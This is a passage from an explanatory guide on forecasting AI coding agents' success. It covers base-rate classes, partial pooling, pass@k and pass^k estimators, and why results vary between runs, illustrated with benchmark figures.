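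*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. It suggests that reviewers choose to spend time on changes that look viable. If so, counting only reviewed pull requests favours the more promising work, which could partly explain why Copilot's rate is 68.0% in the filtered data and 43.0% in the full data. The filter lowered Codex's rate. Half of Codex's requests got a decision in less than an hour, and the filter removes any that maintainers merged without comment.

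The software team therefore has reason to prefer its own log to published merge rates, even if the log is much smaller, because its past tasks share the repository, tests and reviewers with the billing change. If one engineer approves nearly everything and another sends most work back, the team should check whether they reviewed different kinds of work before comparing success rates across those kinds.

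### Which features should define a class

To forecast how a new task will go, a team can group past tasks only by features it knows before the run. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and fail more automated checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. A reviewer can use these facts to decide how carefully to read a finished change, but the team doesn't have them when deciding whether to delegate the task. It does know the module, the kind of work, the quality of the instructions and the expected length.

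The labels should also be accurate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used software to group 9,428 requests by topic, and two of them checked a sample of 100 and judged 87% of the labels correct. Random labelling errors mix the classes and make their success rates look more alike than they are. Labelling a task after seeing the result is worse. If engineers tend to call a task "complex" because the agent failed at it, complex tasks will have a low success rate because of how they were labelled.

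Having different agents attempt the same tasks with the same grader helps show which features matter most. Dan and colleagues did this with the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models in each of three scaffolds, once per task, for a total of 5,778 runs. They then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance in outcomes (solved or failed).

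| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Particular pairing of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Remainder | 65.0% |

The choice of task accounted for about twelve times as much of the variance in success rates as the choice among the three models, and about a hundred times as much as the choice of scaffold. The average success rate was 94%, with standard deviations of about 12 or 13 percentage points between tasks, 4 between models and 1 between scaffolds. To forecast success within this set-up, a delegator would learn more from a different one of the three models' results on very similar tasks than from the same model's results on unrelated tasks.

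The model could matter more in other comparisons. All nine combinations here scored between 84% and 98%, which left little room for differences between models, and including a much weaker model would have increased the model's share. The average can also hide a large effect in one case. For example, the model Inkling solved 91.6% of tasks in one scaffold and 84.1% in another. Some of the task's share is also due to chance, because with only nine runs per task, even equally hard tasks would show somewhat different results.

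The remaining 65% combines luck with any tendency of particular tasks to suit particular models. One run per combination can't separate the two, so the figure doesn't show that 65% of an agent's results are random.

A large task share also doesn't show which visible features make some tasks harder. Broad labels may capture only a little of the difference. The merge rates that Ehsani and colleagues report imply that the kind of work accounts for about 3% of the variance in whether maintainers merged Devin's pull requests, and about 1% for Codex. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 32% for SWE-Bench Pro V2, because AIDev has different tasks and a different standard of success. Still, if a team sorts its log only into features, fixes and documentation, most of the differences between tasks probably remain within those classes.

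### Task length

Length is a natural candidate, since a longer task has more places to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has made no fatal mistake so far has the same chance of making one in every further minute of the task. The agent's chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

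success = 2^(−length / 50% horizon).

The 50% horizon is METR's time horizon. Both the horizon and the task's length are measured in the time a skilled human would need. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If the model were right, a delegator could use one published number to estimate an agent's success rate on tasks of any length.

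The constant-hazard model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, less than a third of that. For a 27-minute task, the model gives a 94% chance of success, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, so a delegator who relied on the model would expect 6 failures in 100 such tasks when METR's estimate implies 20.

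Differences between tasks of the same length could explain the poor fit. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves every 20 minutes on 28% of tasks, and every nine hours on the other 72%. Each kind of task follows the constant-hazard model exactly. Across both kinds, the agent succeeds on about 81% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, which is close to METR's figures. The first kind accounts for most of the failures on short tasks, and the second for nearly all of the successes on long ones. METR's two figures are compatible with this explanation but don't prove it.

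For long tasks, the constant-hazard model errs in the other direction and underestimates the chance of success. METR estimates its horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to success against the logarithm of task length. The curve that passes through both of Claude Opus 4.5's horizons gives about a 40% chance on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon, while the constant-hazard model gives 25%. The team would therefore be safer grouping its own tasks by expected length, say under an hour, one to four hours and longer, and using the success rate in each group. If a long task is also an unfamiliar kind of work, grouping by length alone won't account for all of the risk.

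### Narrow and wide classes

Each criterion the team adds to the definition of a class leaves fewer tasks in it. The eight billing tasks are the closest match for the discount rule, but their 37.5% success rate has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. One more success would have raised it to 50%. The 66% rate from the 100 other features has a standard error of less than 5 points, but it may be wrong for billing work by an unknown amount.

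The expected squared error of a class's rate is its sampling variance plus the square of its bias. The bias is the difference between the class's true rate and the true rate for the work in question. With eight tasks in the narrow class and 100 in the wide one, the wide class gives the better estimate on average unless the agent's true success rate on billing work differs from its rate on other features by more than about 17 points. With 80 billing tasks, a difference of about 3 points would be enough to favour the narrow class.

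A log with many fields also lets people choose the success rate they want. For the discount rule, an engineer who is keen to delegate can cite the 70%, and a wary one can cite the 37.5%. The team can prevent this by defining classes before looking at their success rates. It can test a definition by calculating the rates from earlier tasks in its log and checking how well they predict the outcomes of later ones. If they predict no better than the overall rate, the definition isn't worth using, because it excludes tasks without improving the prediction.

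### Partial pooling

The team doesn't have to choose one class and ignore the other. Partial pooling combines them by treating the wide class's success rate as if it were a certain number of additional tasks in the narrow class:

estimate = (m × wide-class rate + local successes) / (m + local tasks),

where m is the number of tasks that the wide-class rate counts for. Suppose the team gives the 66% a weight of 20 tasks, which is an assumption for now. The estimate for the discount rule is then

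(20 × 0.66 + 3) / (20 + 8) = 16.2 / 28 ≈ 58%.

The eight billing tasks make up 29% of the total weight and have lowered the estimate by eight percentage points. As the team logs more billing tasks, their results will increasingly determine the estimate. With 30 successes in 80 billing tasks, the same formula gives 43%.

The weight m depends on how much the team expects true success rates to differ between classes. It should be large if the agent does about equally well on every part of the code, because results from the other parts are then strong evidence about billing, and small if the agent does very well on some parts and badly on others. A Beta curve can describe how success rates vary across classes, with m equal to α + β. A mean of 66% and an m of 20 correspond to α = 13.2 and β = 6.8.

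| Weight of the wide class (m) | Standard deviation of true rates between classes | Estimate for the discount rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 19 points | 48% |
| 20 tasks | 10 points | 58% |
| 100 tasks | 5 points | 64% |

The team can estimate the weight from its log if it has several classes to compare. Suppose the 100 other features are spread evenly over ten modules, with ten tasks in each, and the success rates of the modules have a standard deviation of 18 points. Chance would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points even if the agent were equally good at every module, so only the excess shows real differences. With p for the average rate and n for the number of tasks per module, the variance of the true rates is

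v = (observed variance − p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − 1/n) = (0.0324 − 0.0224) / 0.9 ≈ 0.011,

and the weight is

m = p(1 − p)/v − 1 ≈ 19.

That is close to the assumed 20, but ten modules are too few to estimate the weight precisely. If the observed standard deviation had been 21 points, the weight would have been about 8. With a standard deviation of 15 points, there would have been no sign of real differences between modules, and the team would have had no reason to move away from 66%. With so few modules, it makes sense to try several weights and see whether the decision about the task changes.

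Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because it uses the data to estimate how much the classes vary. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied a version of it to their 24 topics, which differed greatly in size. Documentation had the most requests, while licence changes and access token management had the fewest. Raw merge rates for the smallest topics would have been mostly noise, so the researchers adjusted each topic's rate towards the overall average, with the largest adjustments for small topics. Licence and token changes were still among the topics with the highest merge rates, while work on integrating language models was among the lowest.

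Partial pooling assumes that the team has no reason to expect billing work to be easier or harder than the wide class. If the engineers know that the billing code has few tests and many undocumented rules, 66% is too optimistic to pull the estimate towards, and they should pool billing with other poorly tested modules instead. Pooled classes also need the same standard of success. The merge rate for features in AIDev is also 66%, but it measures what maintainers accepted, whereas the team's log records what passed its tests.

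### When no class fits

Sometimes no logged task is close enough to the new one. The team's first move to a new payment provider, for example, may differ from every logged task in kind, in length and in what the agent has to know. The team should also rule out a class if all its results come from a configuration that is no longer in use and that the team has no reason to think resembles the current one. The formula for partial pooling will still produce an estimate in these cases, but it will be based on tasks that may have little to do with the new one.

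Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the question so that past cases become comparable. Development projects in different technologies may have unrelated costs, but a forecaster can still compare the percentages by which they went over budget. Similarly, the team could ask how the agent did on tasks that were the first of their kind when it attempted them. The team can use the dates in the log to find the first task in each module and the first use of each outside service. If the agent succeeded on four of twelve such tasks, that is better evidence of how it will do on the payment provider task than its 70% success rate on mostly familiar work.

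The team can also create the missing class by giving the agent a few small pieces of the work, such as connecting to the provider's test system or translating one type of invoice, and having an engineer check each result fully. Success on the pieces doesn't guarantee success on the whole, because the agent also has to make them work together. But if the agent fails two of the first three, the team has a good reason not to hand over the rest. If a small trial is impractical, the team has no base rate for the task and should not use one from the rest of the log.

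## Measuring repeated success with pass@k and pass^k

A base rate estimates the chance that a single run of a new task will succeed, but sometimes the team needs to know about several runs of the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It is useful for tasks like the discount rule, where an engineer can restart the agent if its first attempt fails the tests. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. It is useful for tasks like reconciling the day's payments every night, where one bad run can put wrong figures in the accounts.

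For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, and for k independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k runs fail, so subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one success. With one run, both measures equal p, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run of a task is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten runs, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

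Both formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. A restart breaks this assumption if the agent can see its failed attempt, because it may learn from the mistake or repeat it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that separate runs can also share hidden conditions, such as a common prompt template or cache state.

### From code generation to customer service

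Researchers first used pass@k for short programs. A model writes k programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes the unit tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit Kulal and colleagues with using the measure in 2019. Chen and colleagues introduced a better way to estimate it, along with OpenAI's early coding model Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

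A model can have a high pass@k on tasks that it nearly always fails. One example problem in the paper had a success probability of 0.005 per attempt, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company needs the same request to go well every time. In its tests, an agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model. Every run starts with the same customer request and company database, but the wording of the conversation varies. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

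OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues compared. It averaged 61.2% on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it also shows why pass^k has to be measured from repeated runs and can't be calculated from the average. With the same 61.2% average, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612^8) if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, and 61.2% if it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest.

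*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, that added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also call tools. Li and colleagues ran broadly similar tests on much newer models. By the counts given earlier, GPT-6 Astra has a pass^20 of 46% and a pass@20 of 71%, while Kimi-K3 has 13% and 94%. GPT-6 Astra would therefore be better for work that has to go right every time, and Kimi-K3 for work that is easy to retry and has a reliable check to pick out the good result.

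### Estimating the measures from repeated runs

Suppose the team runs one task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for pass^k gives an estimate of (c/n)^k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, and it is too high on average.

A better estimate comes from looking at every possible group of k runs among the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimate is

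pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is zero if there are fewer than k successes. Each group consists of k independent runs, so each has a probability of p^k of containing only successes. The expected share of all-success groups is therefore also p^k. The groups overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average. An estimate whose average over many repeats equals the true value is unbiased.

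The same argument works for pass@k. Of all the groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, and every other group has at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Chen and colleagues published this second estimator, and Yao and colleagues the first.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the team wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them contains all eight successes. The unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

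The plug-in figure would be exactly right if the team knew that the agent's chance of success was 80%. But an agent with a 65% or 90% chance could also succeed in 8 of 10 runs. The table shows how the estimators would differ over repeated experiments if the true chance were 80%, which makes the true pass^8 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 |
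|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The plug-in estimate is too high on average because the curve p^8 gets steeper as p rises. Observing 90% instead of 80% raises the estimate by 26 points, but observing 70% lowers it by only 11, so lucky and unlucky samples don't cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu explain the same bias by pointing out that the plug-in formula can count one observed success as several separate ones. For pass@k, the plug-in estimate is too low on average.

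Neither estimate is stable when k is close to n. In this example, both have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With one more success, the unbiased estimate rises from 2.2% to 20%, and with two more it rises to 100%. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate for a single task is 100% if every run succeeded and 0% otherwise.

More runs reduce both problems. With 160 successes in 200 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 16.2% and the plug-in estimate is still 16.8%, so the choice of estimator hardly matters. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

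Averaging over many tasks also reduces the noise but not the bias, so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and a few runs of each should use the unbiased estimators. For a single task, "8 successes in 10 runs" is more informative than either estimate of pass^8. The same caution applies when every run succeeds, because the usual formulas then give a standard error of zero, no matter how few runs there were.

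Each run counted in pass@k must also be a complete attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an implementation of pass@5 that counted each unit test as a separate attempt. This gives a program that passes 4 of 10 tests a pass@5 of 98%, even though it is a single failed attempt. A program that passes 40 of 100 tests gets 93%, so the score depends on the number of tests even when the share passed is the same. In a synthetic experiment, the error raised agents' scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

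### Why the average rate is not enough

For a set of tasks, pass@k or pass^k is the average of the values for each task. Putting the overall success rate into the formulas gives a different answer unless all the tasks are equally hard for the agent. The table shows how much the results can vary for agents that all average a 70% success rate, and includes two of the Beta curves introduced earlier.

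| Success probabilities across tasks | pass^3 | pass@3 | pass^10 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 34% | 97% | 3% | almost 100% |
| Beta(7, 3), a broad hump around 70% | 38% | 95% | 9% | 99.9% |
| Beta(0.7, 0.3), mostly near 0% or 100% | 54% | 85% | 38% | 93% |
| 100% on seven tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first and last rows show the limits. With an average success rate of 70%, pass^3 must lie between 34% and 70%, and pass@3 between 70% and 97%. The more the success rates of the tasks differ, the closer both measures come to the average, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result and an extra run changes less. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that the lower limit for pass^k holds for any condition that repeated runs share, including the difficulty of the task.

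The 34% figure applies when the team delegates three different tasks, each drawn at random from its usual work. Each has a 70% chance of success, so the chance that all three succeed is 0.7^3, or 34%, no matter how much the tasks vary in difficulty. For a recurring job, the relevant figure is pass^3, the chance that the agent succeeds on all three runs of one randomly drawn task. This could be as high as 70%.

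*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) cites "empirical testing" for an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%, and uses the 63-point gap as evidence that common metrics overstate reliability. The formulas give these same values for a success probability of 0.7, so they look like a worked example presented as a measurement. A real agent would produce both values only if all its tasks were about equally hard for it.

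Dividing pass^2 by the average success rate gives the chance that the agent will repeat a success on the same task in the next run. At an average of 70%, this chance is 70% if the tasks are equally hard, 85% for the Beta(0.7, 0.3) curve, and 100% if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never on the others. A team that has seen the agent do a particular job well should start from this figure when estimating whether it will succeed again.

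### Gaps in SWE Atlas and DMAIC-Bench

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how large the gap is in longer professional tasks. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 284 tasks from 18 open-source repositories. Of these, 124 required answering questions about a codebase, 90 required writing tests, and 70 required reorganizing code without changing its behavior. Each agent attempted each task three times. To pass, a run had to meet every mandatory item on a checklist applied by a language model. Runs that wrote tests or reorganized code also had to pass automated checks.

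| Configuration | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 7% |
| GPT 5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 38.0% | 28.9% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent | 31.8% | 21.1% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3% |

GPT 5.4 in Codex passed 29.2% of tasks in all three runs. Its average pass rate of 43.5% would imply only about 8% if all tasks were equally hard. When it passed a task in one run, the chance that it also passed the other two was 29.2/43.5, or about 67%. The last two rows have nearly the same average, but Opus 4.6 was consistent on about 19 more tasks than Sonnet 4.6.

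The scaffold may affect the two measures differently. GPT 5.4's average was 5.5 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. Its pass^3 was only 0.3 points higher, which is about one task. Codex therefore seems to have helped mainly on tasks that GPT 5.4 passes some of the time. This reading is tentative because each average has a margin of error of more than three points.

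Grader errors can make an agent look less consistent than it is. If an agent does a task correctly in all three runs, but the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct runs at random, the agent will appear to pass all three only 86% of the time. SWE Atlas uses a language model to judge many checklist items, so some of the gap between pass@1 and pass^3 could come from judging errors.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop or change course when their own results show that they should. Its 97 tasks simulate industrial quality-improvement projects. For example, an agent might first have to check whether a factory's inspectors agree about which parts are defective. If they don't, the agent should not analyze the defect rate, because the analysis would be invalid. An attempt succeeds only if the agent makes every such decision correctly.

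Thirteen agents attempted each task three times. Their pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, and their pass^3 from 10% to 29%. Peng and colleagues report the results separately for three kinds of task, and adding up the tasks behind those figures gives these totals for six of the agents:

| Agent | Passed in all three attempts | Passed in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 of 97 (29%) | 32 of 97 (33%) |
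| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 (24%) | 28 (29%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 (22%) | 36 (37%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19 (20%) | 36 (37%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 18 (19%) | 30 (31%) |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 10 (10%) | 22 (23%) |

The choice of measure changes which agent comes first. GPT-6 Astra has the highest pass^3 of the thirteen, while the two GLM models have the highest pass@3.

The models differ most clearly on the 31 tasks where the correct decision was to end the project early. GPT-6 Astra passed 10 of these tasks in all three attempts and failed the other 21 in all three. GPT-5.6 Luna also passed 10 at least once, but only 3 every time. Three attempts are too few to show that a task is certain to succeed or fail, but a user of GPT-6 Astra would have little reason to retry one of the 21 failures without changing something.

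In one such change, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions telling the agents that a justified early stop counts as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra then chose correctly in 79% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course, up from 23%, but its accuracy in cases where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. With the new instructions, the agent could therefore avoid many of the failures that had been consistent under the old ones.

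The scoring was strict, and an attempt failed if the agent ran an invalid analysis, even if its report then told the reader not to rely on the result. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course. The automatic scoring counted about 80% of such cases as failures. A delegator who cares only about the final report would therefore count more of these attempts as successes.

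### Which measure fits which job

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can make several attempts and recognise a good one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests choose the best of k attempts. A version of Codex that they had trained further on correct programs solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose the program. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

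Retries can be misleading when the checker is unreliable. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of doing a hard task correctly, and the team's tests pass 95% of good results and 30% of bad ones. An engineer restarts the agent until the tests pass, up to ten times. With a perfect checker, this would produce a good result 65% of the time, which is the agent's pass@10. With the team's tests, the engineer gets a passing result 99% of the time but a good one only 26% of the time. The harder the task, the more accurate the checker must be for retries to be useful.

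Pass^k suits repeated jobs in which one failure would spoil the whole series. For example, an accountant might sign off on a month of nightly reconciliations only if every one is correct.

If each failure does separate damage, the average success rate is more useful than pass^k. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a nightly job has only a 37% chance of succeeding 100 nights in a row (pass^100), but on average it will fail about once in those 100 nights. If each failure takes an engineer an hour to repair, the team should expect about one hour of repairs over that period, which is easy to plan for. The expected number of failures in k runs is k(1 − p), so for a given k it depends only on the success rate p.

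A person who delegates a task once and will use whatever comes back needs pass@1, because pass@3 would overstate the agent's chance of success and pass^3 would understate it. The discount rule is such a task if the team allows only one attempt. The scaffold's settings should also match the planned use. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a sampling temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so at least one of the 100 is more likely to be correct. An agent set up to score well on pass@100 may therefore do worse when it gets one attempt.

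Together, these measures can show how a model improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after the fine-tuning described earlier. The fine-tuned version had a higher average success rate and higher pass^k, but there was no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20. The researchers conclude that training mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A team switching to the new version could expect fewer retries, but not success on many tasks that the old version never solved.

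Some researchers treat pass@k as a limit on what an agent can do. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which runs each task eight times, calls pass@8 an indicative ceiling on current capabilities. This is reasonable if the agent stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k is not a limit on what the agent could do after further training, and the results on DMAIC-Bench suggest that changing the instructions can also raise success on tasks where retries don't help.

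### What happens as k grows

One objection to pass^k is that it falls towards zero as k grows on any task where the agent is less than perfect. An agent with a 99% chance of success has a pass^k of 50% at 69 runs and 37% at 100, and an agent with a 99.9% chance falls to 50% at 693 runs. Choosing a large enough k can therefore make any imperfect agent look unreliable, and a careful person would also score badly over enough repetitions. Pass@k has the opposite problem because it rises towards 100% on any task that the agent has some chance of solving. For example, the HumanEval problem with a success probability of 0.005 has a pass@1000 of 99%.

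The objection is a good reason to distrust pass^k when k is unrelated to the work. But if the agent will reconcile payments on 20 nights a month, pass^20 is the chance of a month without a failure, and a low value means that even a fairly good agent is likely to fail at least once in that month. For a 90% chance that all 20 runs succeed, the agent needs a success probability of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%, on each night. Ten or twenty test runs can't establish a rate that high, so the team would need many more runs or a check on each night's result.

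For a whole set of tasks, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, which may be above zero. With the Beta(0.7, 0.3) curve, pass^k is still about 19% at 100 runs because so many tasks have success probabilities very close to 100%. If every task had a 70% chance of success, it would be practically zero after 20 runs. A curve that drops quickly and then levels off suggests a group of tasks that the agent does reliably, which the team could try to identify and delegate with less review. *APEX-Accounting* plots both measures for every k from 1 to 8, so readers can see the shape of the curves and choose the k that fits their work.

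An agent's pass^k can stay the same even when the tasks it solves consistently change. After a change of settings, it might gain ten consistently solved tasks and lose ten others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with this by recording whether the agent solved each task in every run, then comparing settings task by task. It uses McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed to test whether more changed in one direction than chance would explain. If the nightly reconciliation is among the ten lost tasks, an unchanged pass^k for the whole set doesn't help the team.

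## How much results vary between runs, and why

Suppose the team gives the discount rule to its agent twice, with the same instructions, settings and copy of the code. One change passes the tests and the other fails. Agents' results often differ like this between runs with the same setup, and the more often they do, the less the team can infer from one logged success or failure.

### Where chance enters a run

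A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. A temperature setting of 1.0 leaves these probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature favours the likelier tokens, and a temperature of 0 always selects the likeliest one. At higher temperatures, two runs of the discount rule will probably differ within the first sentence of the agent's reasoning.

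Tool calls add more randomness. A test may exceed its time limit because the machine is busy, or a search engine may return different pages from one hour to the next. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list unstable responses, rate limits, and rules for retries and timeouts among the causes of variation. In their tests, a query that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure.

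The person who gave the task can also affect the result, for example by answering the agent's question clearly in one run and vaguely in the next. In benchmarks such as τ-bench, a language model plays the user. In *AgentLens*, a coding benchmark from the software company Explyt (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user is either relaxed or mildly rude and writes new messages in every run. The wording of the first request can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found that some models lost much more accuracy than others.

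### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A temperature of 0 removes the random draw, but two runs can still produce different text because the model's calculations don't always give exactly the same numbers. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

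A model's calculations contain huge numbers of such sums. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how it splits up the sums and the order in which it adds the numbers. The numbers computed in the team's run can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Rabanser and colleagues, citing work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, give changing batch sizes and the varying order of operations on the chip as reasons results differ at temperature 0.

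The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token ranks first. But if two tokens are almost tied, a change in a late decimal place can swap them, and a long run contains many near-ties. Users of the reasoning models that Rabanser and colleagues tested can't choose temperature 0 anyway, because the providers don't offer that setting.

### How an early difference grows

The agent reads its own earlier text before it writes each new token. Once two runs differ by one token, the agent calculates every later probability from different text, so the runs may call different tools, read different files and form different plans.

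*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a paper from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, traces this process. In one pair of runs, the open model Qwen3-32B had to change how a part of Django, a web framework, lists its pages. The temperature was 0, and the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, then put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

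This pair illustrates the process but doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure, because the first run had found the right file and could still have succeeded. In general, the first difference came within about the first 1% of the run. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 delayed the median first difference only from token 5 to token 56.

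Most of these splits don't change the result. Another model in the study, Devstral-2, solved about 49% of tasks in all five runs and about 24% in none. So on nearly three quarters of the tasks, all five runs ended the same way even though their text had diverged almost immediately.

A split between runs does more damage when later steps depend on the step that went wrong. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software, most of which took more than 100 steps. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a company as a customer, then issue invoices and record a payment. It registered the company's contact person as the customer and attached the later records to that person. It lost 10 of the 33 available points because of this mistake, although the check on the customer's name was worth only one.

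The KTH researchers expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, but they didn't test tasks of different lengths. Shi and colleagues multiply the chances of passing each check to explain why agents rarely finish long tasks, as in the earlier ten-step example. This assumes the checks are independent, but in their customer example one error failed several at once. When failures cluster like this, more runs finish without a failure than the multiplication predicts.

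### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the KTH researchers ran three open models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which gave 12 configurations, and repeated the whole benchmark ten times with each, for a total of 60,000 runs. One scaffold, nano-agent, was their own minimal design. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and had been used to train DeepSWE-preview.

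The table gives the average success rate over the ten repetitions, followed by the standard deviation of the single-repetition scores in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
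| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two scores from the same configuration will differ by at least two points about a third of the time, and by at least three points about 16% of the time. Someone who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

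The number of repetitions needed to detect a real difference depends on its size. For a difference Δ between two agents and a standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

repetitions. The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, the researchers calculate that a two-point improvement takes nine repetitions per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36.

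The standard error of 3.2 points on the team's 70% success rate already includes this variation, because each of the 200 tasks contributed the result of one run, and that result was subject to chance. So the team doesn't need to widen its margin of error to allow for it.

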